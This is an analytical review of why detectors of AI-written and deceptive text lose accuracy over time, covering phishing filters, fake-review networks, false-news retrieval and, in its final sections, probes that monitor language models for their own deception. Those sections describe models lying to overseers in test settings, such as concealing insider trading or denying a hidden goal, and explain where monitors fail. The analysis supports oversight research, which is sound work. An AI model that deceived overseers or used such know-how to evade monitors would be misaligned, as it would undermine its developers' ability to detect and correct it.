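Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They used seven language models and six kinds of prompt to generate scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. They trained a separate detector for each combination of model, prompt and type of text, then tested it with one of the three changed at a time. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the test text came from the same combination as the training text.

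Changing the prompt usually did little harm to accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when the prompt included three human-written texts as examples. This is worrying because a fraudster can easily paste three genuine customer reviews or office emails into a prompt. Changing the language model was also mostly harmless, although detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama.

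The largest losses came from changing the kind of text. Detectors trained on abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news articles written by the same model. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, that means they flagged machine texts only 14 percentage points more often than human texts. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news.

Xia and colleagues tested whether 80 features of language, such as verb tense and pronouns, could explain poor transfer between kinds of text. None had a significant relationship with transfer after they corrected for the number of features tested, although the many passive verbs in abstracts had seemed to account for part of abstracts' poor transfer. A detector's owner therefore can't expect to fix the problem by removing one misleading feature.

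*Detecting the Machine* (2026) found a similar contrast. A RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on answers by five other language models. A DeBERTa detector with the same training scored 0.499 to 0.607 on a different collection of answers, whichever model wrote them. The five models were small, open and fairly old, so the RoBERTa detector's result may not extend to a release as different from its predecessors as GPT-5.

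In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on text from newer models. A classifier that scored an F1 of 96.9% on PAN, a collection of essays, news and fiction, scored 67.2% on COLING, which covers a wider range of subjects. The next table shows how often two of their other classifiers missed text from recent models.

| Language model | Missed by the classifier trained on PAN | Missed by the classifier trained on COLING |
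|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Each classifier had trouble with a different model, so neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3 Pro was harder for every classifier to detect. But this test contained no human text, so a classifier could miss very little by flagging nearly everything. On a separate test, the classifier trained on COLING wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, a false positive rate of 74%. It relied heavily on the number of paragraphs, which anyone could change by adding line breaks. The machine-written texts it caught typically had one paragraph, while the human texts it correctly passed typically had 17.

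Combining detectors that use different evidence can make a fix work better on new kinds of text. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, averaged the scores of a neural network, a measure of how predictable the text is, and a classifier based on style. On text by GPT-4, which the neural network had not seen in training, the network alone was 87.5% accurate and the combination was 91.6% accurate. On text that another program had paraphrased, the combination raised accuracy from 73.1% to 87.3%. It still wrongly flagged 5.8% of human-written scientific articles, and the models that generated the test text are all now old.

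These results suggest that retraining a phishing filter requires examples of many kinds of scam and many styles of prompt, as well as samples from many language models. A filter retrained on a thousand fake invoices from each of ten models could still do poorly on fake delivery notices from those same models.

### Flagging everything that AI wrote

An authorship detector identifies text written by AI, whether or not it is deceptive, so it becomes less useful for catching deception as honest people adopt AI. Some owners may still choose one to avoid labelling deception. Its training data are easy to produce, because anyone can ask a new model for a few thousand texts on the day of its release. It can also be extremely accurate on familiar kinds of text, as Schäfer's review detector was.

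In a hypothetical set of a million messages, 1% are deceptive, and language models wrote half of those. An authorship detector catches 95% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 0.1% of human text. The table shows how the detector's results change as honest writers' use of AI grows.

| | No honest message uses AI | 2% use AI | 30% use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages flagged | 4,755 | 4,755 | 4,755 |
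| Honest AI-written messages flagged | 0 | 18,810 | 282,150 |
| Honest human-written messages flagged | 990 | 970 | 693 |
| Precision for deception | 82.8% | 19.4% | 1.7% |

In all three columns, the same detector identifies authorship equally well and catches just under half of the deceptive messages. It misses the rest because it fails to flag nearly all the deceptive messages that people wrote. By the last column, it also flags more than a quarter of honest messages.

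A more accurate authorship detector would barely help. If it made no errors at all about authorship, precision in the last column would still be 1.7%. To see why, let s be the machine-written share of deceptive messages and h the machine-written share of honest ones. If the detector catches a share r of machine text and wrongly flags a share f of human text, then

recall for deception − false positive rate = (s − h) × (r − f).

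Better detection raises r − f, but can't make up for a small s − h. If half of deceptive messages and half of honest ones are machine-written, s − h is zero and a flag carries no information about deception. Business email compromise could reach that point early. Hao and colleagues estimated that language models wrote about 14% of those messages by April 2025. If 14% of honest office email is also machine-written, a flag doesn't help detect this fraud. If the honest share is higher, a flagged message is less likely than average to be fraudulent.

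An authorship detector is the right tool where the rules ban AI writing itself, for instance on a review site. Its output can also be one of several signals in a deception detector, as long as the owner keeps updating that signal's weight.

### The best any retrained detector can do

If deceptive and honest texts become too similar, no amount of retraining will separate them. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit for any detector that judges one text at a time:

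AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks two random texts, one of each kind, in the right order. TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

The proof starts from the fact that recall can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. The best conceivable curve of recall against false positive rate therefore starts at a recall of TV, rises at 45 degrees until recall reaches 1, and stays there. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula.

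With TV = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With TV = 0.2, it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would put about a third of pairs in the wrong order. A filter that must catch 90% of deceptive texts with a false positive rate of only 1% needs far more separation, with a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that telling machine text from human text would become harder as better models imitated people more closely. Their evidence was limited. They found that the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text fell as model size increased among versions of GPT-2, but only after they reduced the vocabulary to five symbols, because nobody can calculate TV directly for real text.

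Any working detector's recall minus its false positive rate is a minimum for TV. With a threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts, Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors typically caught 99.9% of rewrites by a model they had trained on, so TV was about 0.99 or more for most of those models. At least with simple prompts, machine text has not come close to the limit. The detectors failed on new releases because they were outdated, which retraining can fix.

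The theorem holds for any two kinds of text, including deceptive and honest text, which may be much harder to tell apart. In Soldner's phone reviews, where only truthfulness differed, recall exceeded the false positive rate by just 21 to 40 percentage points. The true TV could be higher, since a better detector might find more differences. But if the TV were 0.4, no detector that read single reviews could have an AUROC above 0.82.

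A limit on detecting machine authorship doesn't imply a limit on detecting deception, or vice versa. A filter could still catch scams by their demands for passwords even if machine text became identical to human text. Recognising machine text, however easy it stayed, wouldn't separate a model's false news story from its true one, since the two could differ by a single "not".

### More text from the same source

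The theorem limits what a detector can learn from one text. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that defenders often have many texts from the same source, such as all the posts of a social media account. If the texts are independent, the distance between collections of human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially as the number of texts grows. With enough texts, detection is therefore possible as long as the two kinds of text differ at all.

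Suppose a detector flags 60% of a fake reviewer's reviews and 40% of an honest customer's. Such a detector is nearly useless on a single review. But if the site flags an account when more than half of its reviews are flagged, then with 25 reviews per account it catches 85% of fake reviewers and wrongly flags 15% of honest customers. With 101 reviews per account, it catches 98% of fake reviewers and wrongly flags 2% of honest customers.

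In Chakraborty's formula, the number of texts needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving the total variation distance (TV) quadruples the number needed. In one of their experiments, giving a simple authorship classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent text should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else probably helped, perhaps the reuse of the same texts in many pairs. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts.

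For deception, the method works when every text from a source has the same label. It suits an account that sells fake reviews, because the site can delete the old reviews once enough have accumulated for detection. Email is harder, because the first victims may have paid before the hundredth message arrives. A phishing campaign's messages may also be rewordings of one original. Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection requires more texts when the texts are dependent, so a hundred near-copies may provide little more evidence than one.

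Pooling is much less useful against a hijacked business account, where one fraudulent request may follow years of genuine email. If one message in 100 is deceptive, the distance between that account's mail and an honest account's is a hundredth of the distance between deceptive and honest messages. By the same formula, the defender would need 10,000 times as many messages as for an account that sends only deceptive ones. A news site that mixes a few false stories with many true ones is hard to detect for the same reason. An authorship detector might still work if a language model writes all of the site's articles, but it couldn't pick out the false ones.

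Chakraborty's result also describes the best possible detector, which uses exact information about how the two kinds of text currently differ. A fixed detector lacks that information, and drift can even reverse its scores, as seems to have happened with some of Singh's restyled news. If it then flagged 40% of deceptive texts and 60% of honest ones, judging each account by 101 texts would raise the error rate, because it would catch 2% of the deceivers and flag 98% of the honest writers.

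## Whether evidence other than wording lasts longer

Judging an account by a hundred of its reviews already goes beyond the wording of any one text. Email-security firms and some researchers on fake reviews go further and claim that a detector lasts longer if it relies on something a deceiver can't cheaply change. A change that evades a filter pays only if the extra messages delivered are worth more than the change costs. Language models have cut the cost of changing the wording to a fraction of a cent, but they haven't made it cheaper to buy a product or recruit a thousand strangers.

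| Evidence | What the detector observes | How a deceiver gets round it | Cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The text | Has a language model rewrite it | Josten and Weis paid 0.17 cents an email |
| Sender's reputation | The history of the sender's domain | Registers a new domain | Heiding and colleagues estimate one cent an email |
| Sender's identity | Whether the domain belongs to the organisation named | Hijacks an account there, or names no organisation | Unknown for hijacking; nothing for leaving out the name |
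| Purchase records | Whether the reviewer bought the product | Refunds a real buyer | The price plus fees, less what the sale brings in |
| Links between reviewers | Whether products share unusually many reviewers | Finds reviewers who work for no other seller | Unknown |
| Outside facts | Whether other sources agree | Chooses errors that are hard to check, or plants supporting articles | A few rounds of rewriting, or the work of placing articles |
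| Account behaviour | Logins, requests and working documents | Moves to a service that keeps no such records | Unknown |

Some of this evidence costs little more to fake than wording. If a new domain costs one cent an email and raises the chance of delivery by 25 percentage points, a fraudster profits from using it whenever a delivered email is worth more than four cents. Fraudsters can therefore easily evade a blocklist of bad domains by registering new ones. They can't register a bank's real domain at that price, so checking whether the sender's domain belongs to the bank should work for longer, at least against those who claim to be the bank.

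### Senders and links in email

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* measures how much a detector gains from information beyond the text. Its dataset, PhishFuzzer, contains 3,300 real emails and six machine-written variants of each, for a total of 23,100. Two language models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified the emails as phishing, spam or valid, once from the subject and body alone and once with the sender, links and attachment names as well.

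| | Qwen, text only | Qwen, all evidence | Gemini, text only | Gemini, all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for phishing | 0.893 | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.958 |
| Phishing emails labelled valid | 1,190 | 882 | 33 | 13 |
| Recall on spam | 25.1% | 19.1% | 28.7% | 24.7% |

The extra evidence also cut the number of valid emails that Gemini labelled as phishing from 398 to 215. It made both models worse at recognising spam, perhaps because a company that sends unwanted advertising from its own domain has nothing false in its address.

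The gain for phishing is modest, even though the dataset favours it. A language model invented most of the links and attachment names. Toth and colleagues told it to use only look-alike or invented domains for phishing, while valid emails could have real official ones. They assumed that other checks would stop anyone forging an official domain. That is reasonable, but those checks wouldn't stop phishing sent from a hijacked account, because it comes from the official domain.

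#### Checking who the sender claims to be

*PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that checks the sender's claimed identity. A small neural network picks out the phrases that identify the claimed sender and any instruction to act, such as "click here". The program then looks up the claimed organisation in a list of 3,650 organisations and their official email domains. It flags the email if the sender's domain doesn't match and the email contains an instruction to act. For claims like "Dear colleague", it checks whether the sender and recipient share a domain.

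Liu and colleagues tested the detector PiMRef on 14,672 phishing emails that a language model had tailored to 681 researchers. They then had GPT-4o reorder the parts of 500 of these emails and move the link, without changing the claimed identity or purpose. The table compares PiMRef with other detectors.

| Detector | Honest emails flagged | Phishing from 2015–2023 caught | Generated phishing caught | Reordered phishing caught |
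|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiMRef | 1.2% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% |
| ChatSpamDetector (uses GPT-4) | 9.9% | 36.6% | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| HelpHed (stacking version) | 14.6% | 91.5% | 96.3% | 1.6% |
| D-Fence | 97.1% | 82.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Rspamd | 3.9% | 50.6% | 0.3% | 0% |

Reordering lowered PiMRef's recall by about five points and ChatSpamDetector's by 28, while HelpHed went from catching nearly everything to catching almost nothing. Yet HelpHed and D-Fence also use evidence other than wording. HelpHed relies heavily on how the email's content is encoded, and D-Fence on how many servers the email passed through, which also varies among honest organisations. Such evidence can be as fragile as wording if the fraud doesn't depend on it.

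The comparison probably makes PiMRef look better than it is. Nobody sent the generated emails, so a filter like Rspamd had no real delivery route or sending history to check. PiMRef also depends on wording. When Liu and colleagues dropped the requirement for an instruction, the share of honest emails it flagged rose from 1.2% to 13.8%. PiMRef missed emails with indirect prompts such as "Surprise in your inbox", much as the text-based detectors in the phishing benchmark missed emails with less explicit requests.

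PiMRef wrongly flagged 250 of the 90,155 honest emails in a larger collection, or 0.28%. Many came from organisations that use another company's domain, such as *Wall Street Journal* newsletters sent from dowjones.com. Ten senders accounted for 216 of the 250 errors, so a short list of exceptions would help.

Three volunteers also ran PiMRef on their own mail, where 90.3% of its flags were correct. But the researchers had sent 87 of the 93 known phishing emails as a test. The published rates imply that PiMRef caught all 93 and raised ten false alarms. Without the test emails, it would have caught six real attacks and raised the same ten false alarms, a precision of about 38%.

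#### Hijacked accounts and missing senders

Liu and colleagues exclude hijacked accounts and business email compromise from PiMRef's scope. That is a large exclusion, since most of the costly attacks that Kumar and Allen counted used compromised accounts. PiMRef also ignores emails in which the sender claims no identity, such as "Are you at your desk?" Liu and colleagues argue that vagueness makes an email less convincing, which is probably true of a fake bank notice, but it matters much less to a fraudster who only wants a reply.

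In their benchmark of ten detectors, Chen, Wu and colleagues found that PiMRef did little better than guessing on both human-written and machine-written email. They caution that their tests lacked signals available to a working email system. PiMRef compares the identity claimed in an email with the sender's address, which it can't do when the address is missing. About one in six emails in Liu's larger honest collection had no address. Missing addresses may therefore explain the low score. Scoring PiMRef only on the benchmark emails with genuine sender addresses would test this explanation.

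Cloudflare had argued that attackers can't fake a business relationship, but its later *From reactive to proactive* (2026) describes a case where wording helped catch phishing. Emails that imitated ordinary sales offers often got past systems based on rules or reputation, so the company trained a model on how these emails phrase requests and establish credibility, and combined its score with evidence about senders and links. Customers' reports of missed emails of this kind fell from 965 a day in the third quarter of 2025 to 769 a day in the fourth. Attackers may have sent fewer of them, and Cloudflare kept updating the model, so the figures don't show how long a fixed version would stay accurate.

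### Purchases and shared reviewers

Meng and colleagues saw purchase verification as the main protection against machine-written reviews. It stops someone from posting a thousand reviews of a product nobody bought, but it doesn't stop a seller from paying real customers for reviews. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) surveyed 36 agents and 38 reviewers in this trade.

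In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues watched sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product on Amazon and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the price through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. The purchase was real, so a check for whether the reviewer had bought the product would have passed the review. Even if the seller lost only $5 on each review, that would be about 3,000 times what Josten and Weis paid to rewrite an email.

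He and colleagues identified about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought reviews and compared them with 2,714 competing products. They drew a network in which two products are linked if the same person reviewed both. One useful measure was the clustering coefficient. For a product linked to k others, with e links among those others, it is

2e/[k(k − 1)].

If a kettle shares reviewers with ten other products, those ten form 45 possible pairs. If 27 of the pairs also share reviewers, the kettle's clustering coefficient is 0.6. A high value suggests that the same group of people is reviewing all the products.

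Products that recruit reviewers tend to share some of them because the pool of recruits is relatively small. The Facebook groups had about 16,000 members each on average. Two products that each draw 50 reviewers at random from one group of that size will share an average of 50²/16,000, or about 0.16, reviewers. If they draw from the 6.1 million people who reviewed Amazon's home and kitchen products, they will share an average of about 0.0004. A seller could hide the overlap by recruiting from a pool hundreds of times larger, but a language model can't supply the real customers needed to fill it.

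He and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence and tested it on products left out of the training data.

| Evidence | AUROC | Review buyers caught | Other products flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Text of the reviews | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All of these | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

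The network's advantage over text was only three points of AUROC, so the main reason to use it is that it may stay accurate longer. He et al. argued that sellers would find the network costly to manipulate, but they didn't test this. Sellers of some competing products may have bought reviews elsewhere, in which case some of the apparent false alarms were correct.

In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used public data to identify 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had observed independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products seen in recruitment groups. They estimate that about one in eight of Amazon's verified five-star reviews in a 2023 collection is part of a pattern of coordinated recruitment. If that is roughly right, a verified purchase is weak evidence that a review is honest, and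 studies that use verified reviews as a control group, as Lerman and colleagues did with Trustpilot, may have dishonest reviews in that group.

### Facts from other sources

A detector of false news can check a story against other reports of the same event. Usually a program searches for related articles and gives them to a language model along with the story, a method called retrieval. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) tested how well this works against a generator that learns from the detector.

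The researchers began with 431 NBC News stories from March 2024, after the training data of the tested models ended. A GPT-4o generator introduced believable errors into each story. A GPT-4o detector with access to a news archive then rated the story's plausibility and gave reasons to doubt it, which the generator used to write the next version. After six rounds and a manual check, 402 true stories and 402 false ones remained. The table shows the AUROC of GPT-4o as a detector on the first and last versions.

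| Evidence available to the detector | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| The story alone | 0.585 | 0.488 |
| Story and five articles from the archive | 0.824 | 0.649 |
| Story and five Google results | 0.931 | 0.861 |

Outside facts made the detector much more accurate, even at the end, but it still lost accuracy. The loss was largest with the archive, which the generator had been trained against, and smaller with Google, which it had not been trained against. Some of what the generator learned was therefore specific to one set of sources.

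The facts were still available. Chen, Huang and Dhingra used Google to check 100 of the final stories, with the labels hidden, and got 99% right. The detector, a language model, had trouble using the evidence it had. One true story described a low turnout in an Iranian election. The generator's first version moved the election to Saudi Arabia and scored 2.06 out of 10 for plausibility, because Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. By the fifth round, the generator had moved the election back to Iran, changed the day from Friday to Saturday, and blamed earlier protests on local disputes and a collapsed building. The detector's explanation pointed out the wrong day, but the story still scored 9.17.

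Explanations based on the archive helped the generator most. After six rounds, the detector's AUROC was 0.649, compared with 0.714 when the explanations came from a detector without retrieval. A platform could withhold its reasons from suspected deceivers, though human fact-checkers normally publish theirs.

New events are harder to check because there may be no other reports to find. Without retrieval, GPT-4o gave some true stories scores as low as 3.3. Retrieval raised the average score for true stories from 7.8 to 9.3, but the researchers had told the detector that the date was March 26, about two weeks or more after the events. In the first hour after an earthquake, a search may return nothing, or the same false rumour. Deceivers can also create false sources. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that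 an Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. A detector searching for confirmation might find one of these articles.

### What account records reveal

The same set of bans shows that a text can reveal little about the deception behind it. On October 8, 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, OpenAI announced that it had closed ChatGPT accounts behind the Iranian operation and a Russian one in Latin America. The Russian operators ran a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented person. They hired local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the center published was original research by these employees, not machine-written text.

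The deception was about who controlled the center. Employees wrote that research, so an authorship detector would have had no basis for flagging it, and neither would a deception detector if the employees believed what they wrote.

The operators disclosed this by using ChatGPT for office work. They mostly had it write reports to a superior, and Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign content. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, says the reports revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI could describe the operation because of these reports, but something else may have first drawn its attention to the accounts.

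OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports and write code to log in automatically to several social media platforms. The company said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

Such records are hard to fake convincingly, but an operator can easily avoid leaving any with OpenAI by running a downloadable model on a private computer. A social media company could still observe the accounts that post the material, though it wouldn't see the reports to the boss.

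### How long the evidence has lasted

Researchers have tracked little evidence other than wording over time, and one of the few clear series counts against the claim that such evidence lasts longer. Fernando and Komninos' classifier lost recall on later phishing even though it used web addresses instead of prose, so relying on links doesn't seem to guarantee that a detector stays accurate.

PiMRef's results over time are more encouraging, though incomplete. Its neural network was trained on phishing from a 2005 collection and honest email from Enron. It caught 91% of the phishing from 2015 to 2023, 93% from 2023 and 2024, and 81% from a university's spam feed that ran from late 2024 to April 2026. One version of HelpHed, trained on the same data, caught 54%, 27% and 44% of the phishing in these three sets. However, the spam feed contained only emails that Rspamd had already flagged. Liu and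 colleagues also built PiMRef's list of official domains with a model from 2025, so only part of the detector was old. The list will go out of date as organisations change domains, and looking up each one takes about seven minutes of automated searching.

Chen, Huang and Dhingra tested language models on claims that Snopes had fact-checked between 2016 and 2024. Without web search, GPT-4o judged the older claims almost perfectly but did worse on claims from around or after the end of its training data. Giving it Google results largely restored its accuracy. A model that isn't retrained can therefore remain useful if it has access to new evidence, but the search results may have included fact-checkers' verdicts, which the model could have copied.

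On political claims from the website PolitiFact, by contrast, models without retrieval became better at spotting the false ones over the years, even after their training data ended, apparently because the false claims had become more sensational. A detector that used outside facts could therefore have looked increasingly reliable on these claims even if those facts didn't help.

It is still mostly an assumption that links between reviewers remain useful for detection. In 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, He and colleagues identified review buyers, and Overgoor and colleagues found similar patterns in data from 2023. This suggests sellers were still using shared pools of reviewers, but the two studies used different methods, so their results can't show whether a fixed detector lost accuracy. There is even less evidence about account behaviour. OpenAI's reports describe the operations it caught,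 and a growing list could mean better detection or more operations.

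## Whether the record carries over to monitors of AI systems

An AI company can observe far more about its own system than an email provider can about a fraudster. It can log every action, read the reasoning the model writes before answering, and record the numbers the network computes along the way. A monitor that uses these might stay accurate longer than a spam filter. But fixed spam filters and fake-review detectors have often lost accuracy when the writer changed, and AI companies replace their models frequently, which suggests that a fixed monitor of a model's own deception would lose accuracy too.

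In the table, the first three rows support that inference and the other four count against it.

| Premise | Fraud and fake reviews | A developer's own AI system |
|---|---|---|
| New models change the inputs | Yes, as fast as deceivers adopt them | Yes, as fast as the developer releases them |
| Something favours whatever the detector misses | Attackers who keep what gets through | Training, if the monitor's results affect the reward |
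| Labelled examples come from older writers | Usually | Usually, and researchers dispute the labels |
| The defender controls the deceiver | No | Largely, through training |
| The defender sees more than the final text | Senders, links and purchases | Actions, reasoning and internal activity |
| The defender can retest before each change | Rarely | Yes, but the model may recognise the test |
| The deceiver chooses the model | Yes | No |

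The last row describes an advantage for monitors, which only have to work on the models that their developer releases. A fraudster who learns that a detector can't recognise GPT-5's text can switch to GPT-5.

The first row offers only limited reassurance about monitors of AI systems, because the text they check can change much faster than spam did. Language models took about 29 months to account for half of spam, which gave filter operators time to notice. A developer can move every user to a new model in a day, so if a monitor works badly on that model, the whole drop in recall happens at once. The developer knows the date in advance, which makes the drop easier to prepare for, but nothing reduces it if the preparation fails.

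### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents a word, or part of one, as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads this list, h, and computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

A probe flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. It calculates the score the same way the old word-count detectors did, but uses activations instead of word counts. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, without changing the language model. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

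Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a deception probe in this way in 2025. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), such probes usually learn from instruction pairs, in which the same statement appears once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive, so the probe can't use the statement's wording to distinguish the two cases. One test setting was a simulated trading firm, where the model could trade on an inside tip and then had to tell its boss whether it had done so.

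Shire and Kim (2026) report in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that this probe separated deceptive responses from control responses with an AUROC above 0.998. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the control responses, it missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset. Recall therefore exceeded the false positive rate by 95 points, compared with 21 to 40 points for the phone reviews in which only truthfulness differed. Deception may be easier to detect from a model's internal activity than from a person's writing. But the gap would also be large if the control responses differed from the deceptive ones in ways other than honesty, as the hotel reviews did.

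*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt rather than the lie.

#### One probe, many kinds of lie

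Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. *The Geometry of Lies* describes the three probes in the benchmark. One was trained on instruction pairs, another was applied after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a scripted "No", and the third was trained on the benchmark.

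On a dataset built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only the third probe detected the lies. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, but the two probes built without examples from the benchmark didn't detect it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that the detectors often failed when researchers applied them to a different type of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie.

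*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but they missed flattering lies and lies in settings that invert the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on the inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, so it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one.

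A single broad probe may work less well than probes chosen for each type of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, raised the AUC by 0.032 with one universal probe and by 0.108 when they picked the best probe for each type. They picked those probes after seeing the results, so the 0.108 gain is an upper estimate. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

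This means a fixed monitor can lose accuracy for reasons that have little to do with style. If an old model mostly lied when told to and a new one mostly lies to please the user, the monitor's recall could collapse even if the network represents each kind of lie as it did before. Training may also change those representations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred between flattery and the paper's other categories of truth much better in base models than in models trained for chat.

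Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for probes in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources and trained larger probes that read several layers and many words at once. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on an outside test of AI agents, and performance improved with more training data and larger monitored models. The best monitor that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 on the same test, so the internal evidence added only 0.01 there.

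Access to the model's activations mattered far more in another test. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two versions of a model that gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but only one version was lying. The text could not distinguish the lies from the true denials. The probe, using evidence of a kind no email filter has, caught 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%.

### Labels for what a model believes

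Measuring recall requires knowing which responses are deceptive. Soldner and colleagues knew this in the phone-review experiment because they had asked owners to lie or tell the truth about phones they had used. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers have no comparable way to produce reliable examples from AI systems. Their paper concerns strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome.

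Some apparent deception may only be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably also responding to a cue, without considering what Alice believes. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers would have to vary the situation, for instance by making the listener openly sceptical, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

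Role-play causes a different difficulty. One published honesty test gives the model the role of a Secret Service agent who guards classified material under the White House and is the only person who knows about a recent incident there. The user, playing the president, asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as in a novel. The test counts this as dishonest, though Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anybody.

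Prompts can also change what a model believes, to the extent that a model believes anything. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it continued to say so under most questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. It could therefore be a mistake to label the first case a lie because Gemini gives a different name elsewhere.

A deception test can count an answer as a lie even when the model is open about what it is doing. An early version of one *Liars' Bench* dataset asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, warned that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and counted a wrong answer as a lie. But Gemma 3 often picked a wrong answer and immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

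These problems affect estimates of decay as well as estimates of accuracy. A probe might catch 95% of real deception and 20% of role-play that the test labels as deception. If role-play makes up 10% of the "deceptive" examples from an old model, the probe's measured recall is 87.5%. If it makes up 40% of those from a newer model, measured recall is 65%. The probe appears to have lost 22.5 points, although it detects real deception as well as before. Such an increase in role-play is plausible, because Smith and colleagues found that larger, newer models generally judged the White House test and others like it less believable as real prompts.

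Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by detecting knowing falsehoods, whatever the motive. Most of their examples contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as a search result, so a reader can label them without guessing at the model's goals. This approach leaves out misleading statements that are true and doesn't settle whether a character's lie in a story counts. Smith and colleagues had considered it and thought it useful but incomplete. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which examines eight earlier probes, notes that some "deception" probes had in effect been trained on lies.

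### The same probe on the next model

Nobody appears to have published a test of a deception probe trained on one model generation and applied unchanged to the next. The closest test is by Shire and Kim, whose probes detect harmful requests. They trained linear probes on one version of a model, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, and then replaced the model but kept the probe and threshold. They ran 18 main comparisons on small open models.

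| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, raw to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, raw versions | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, chat versions | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
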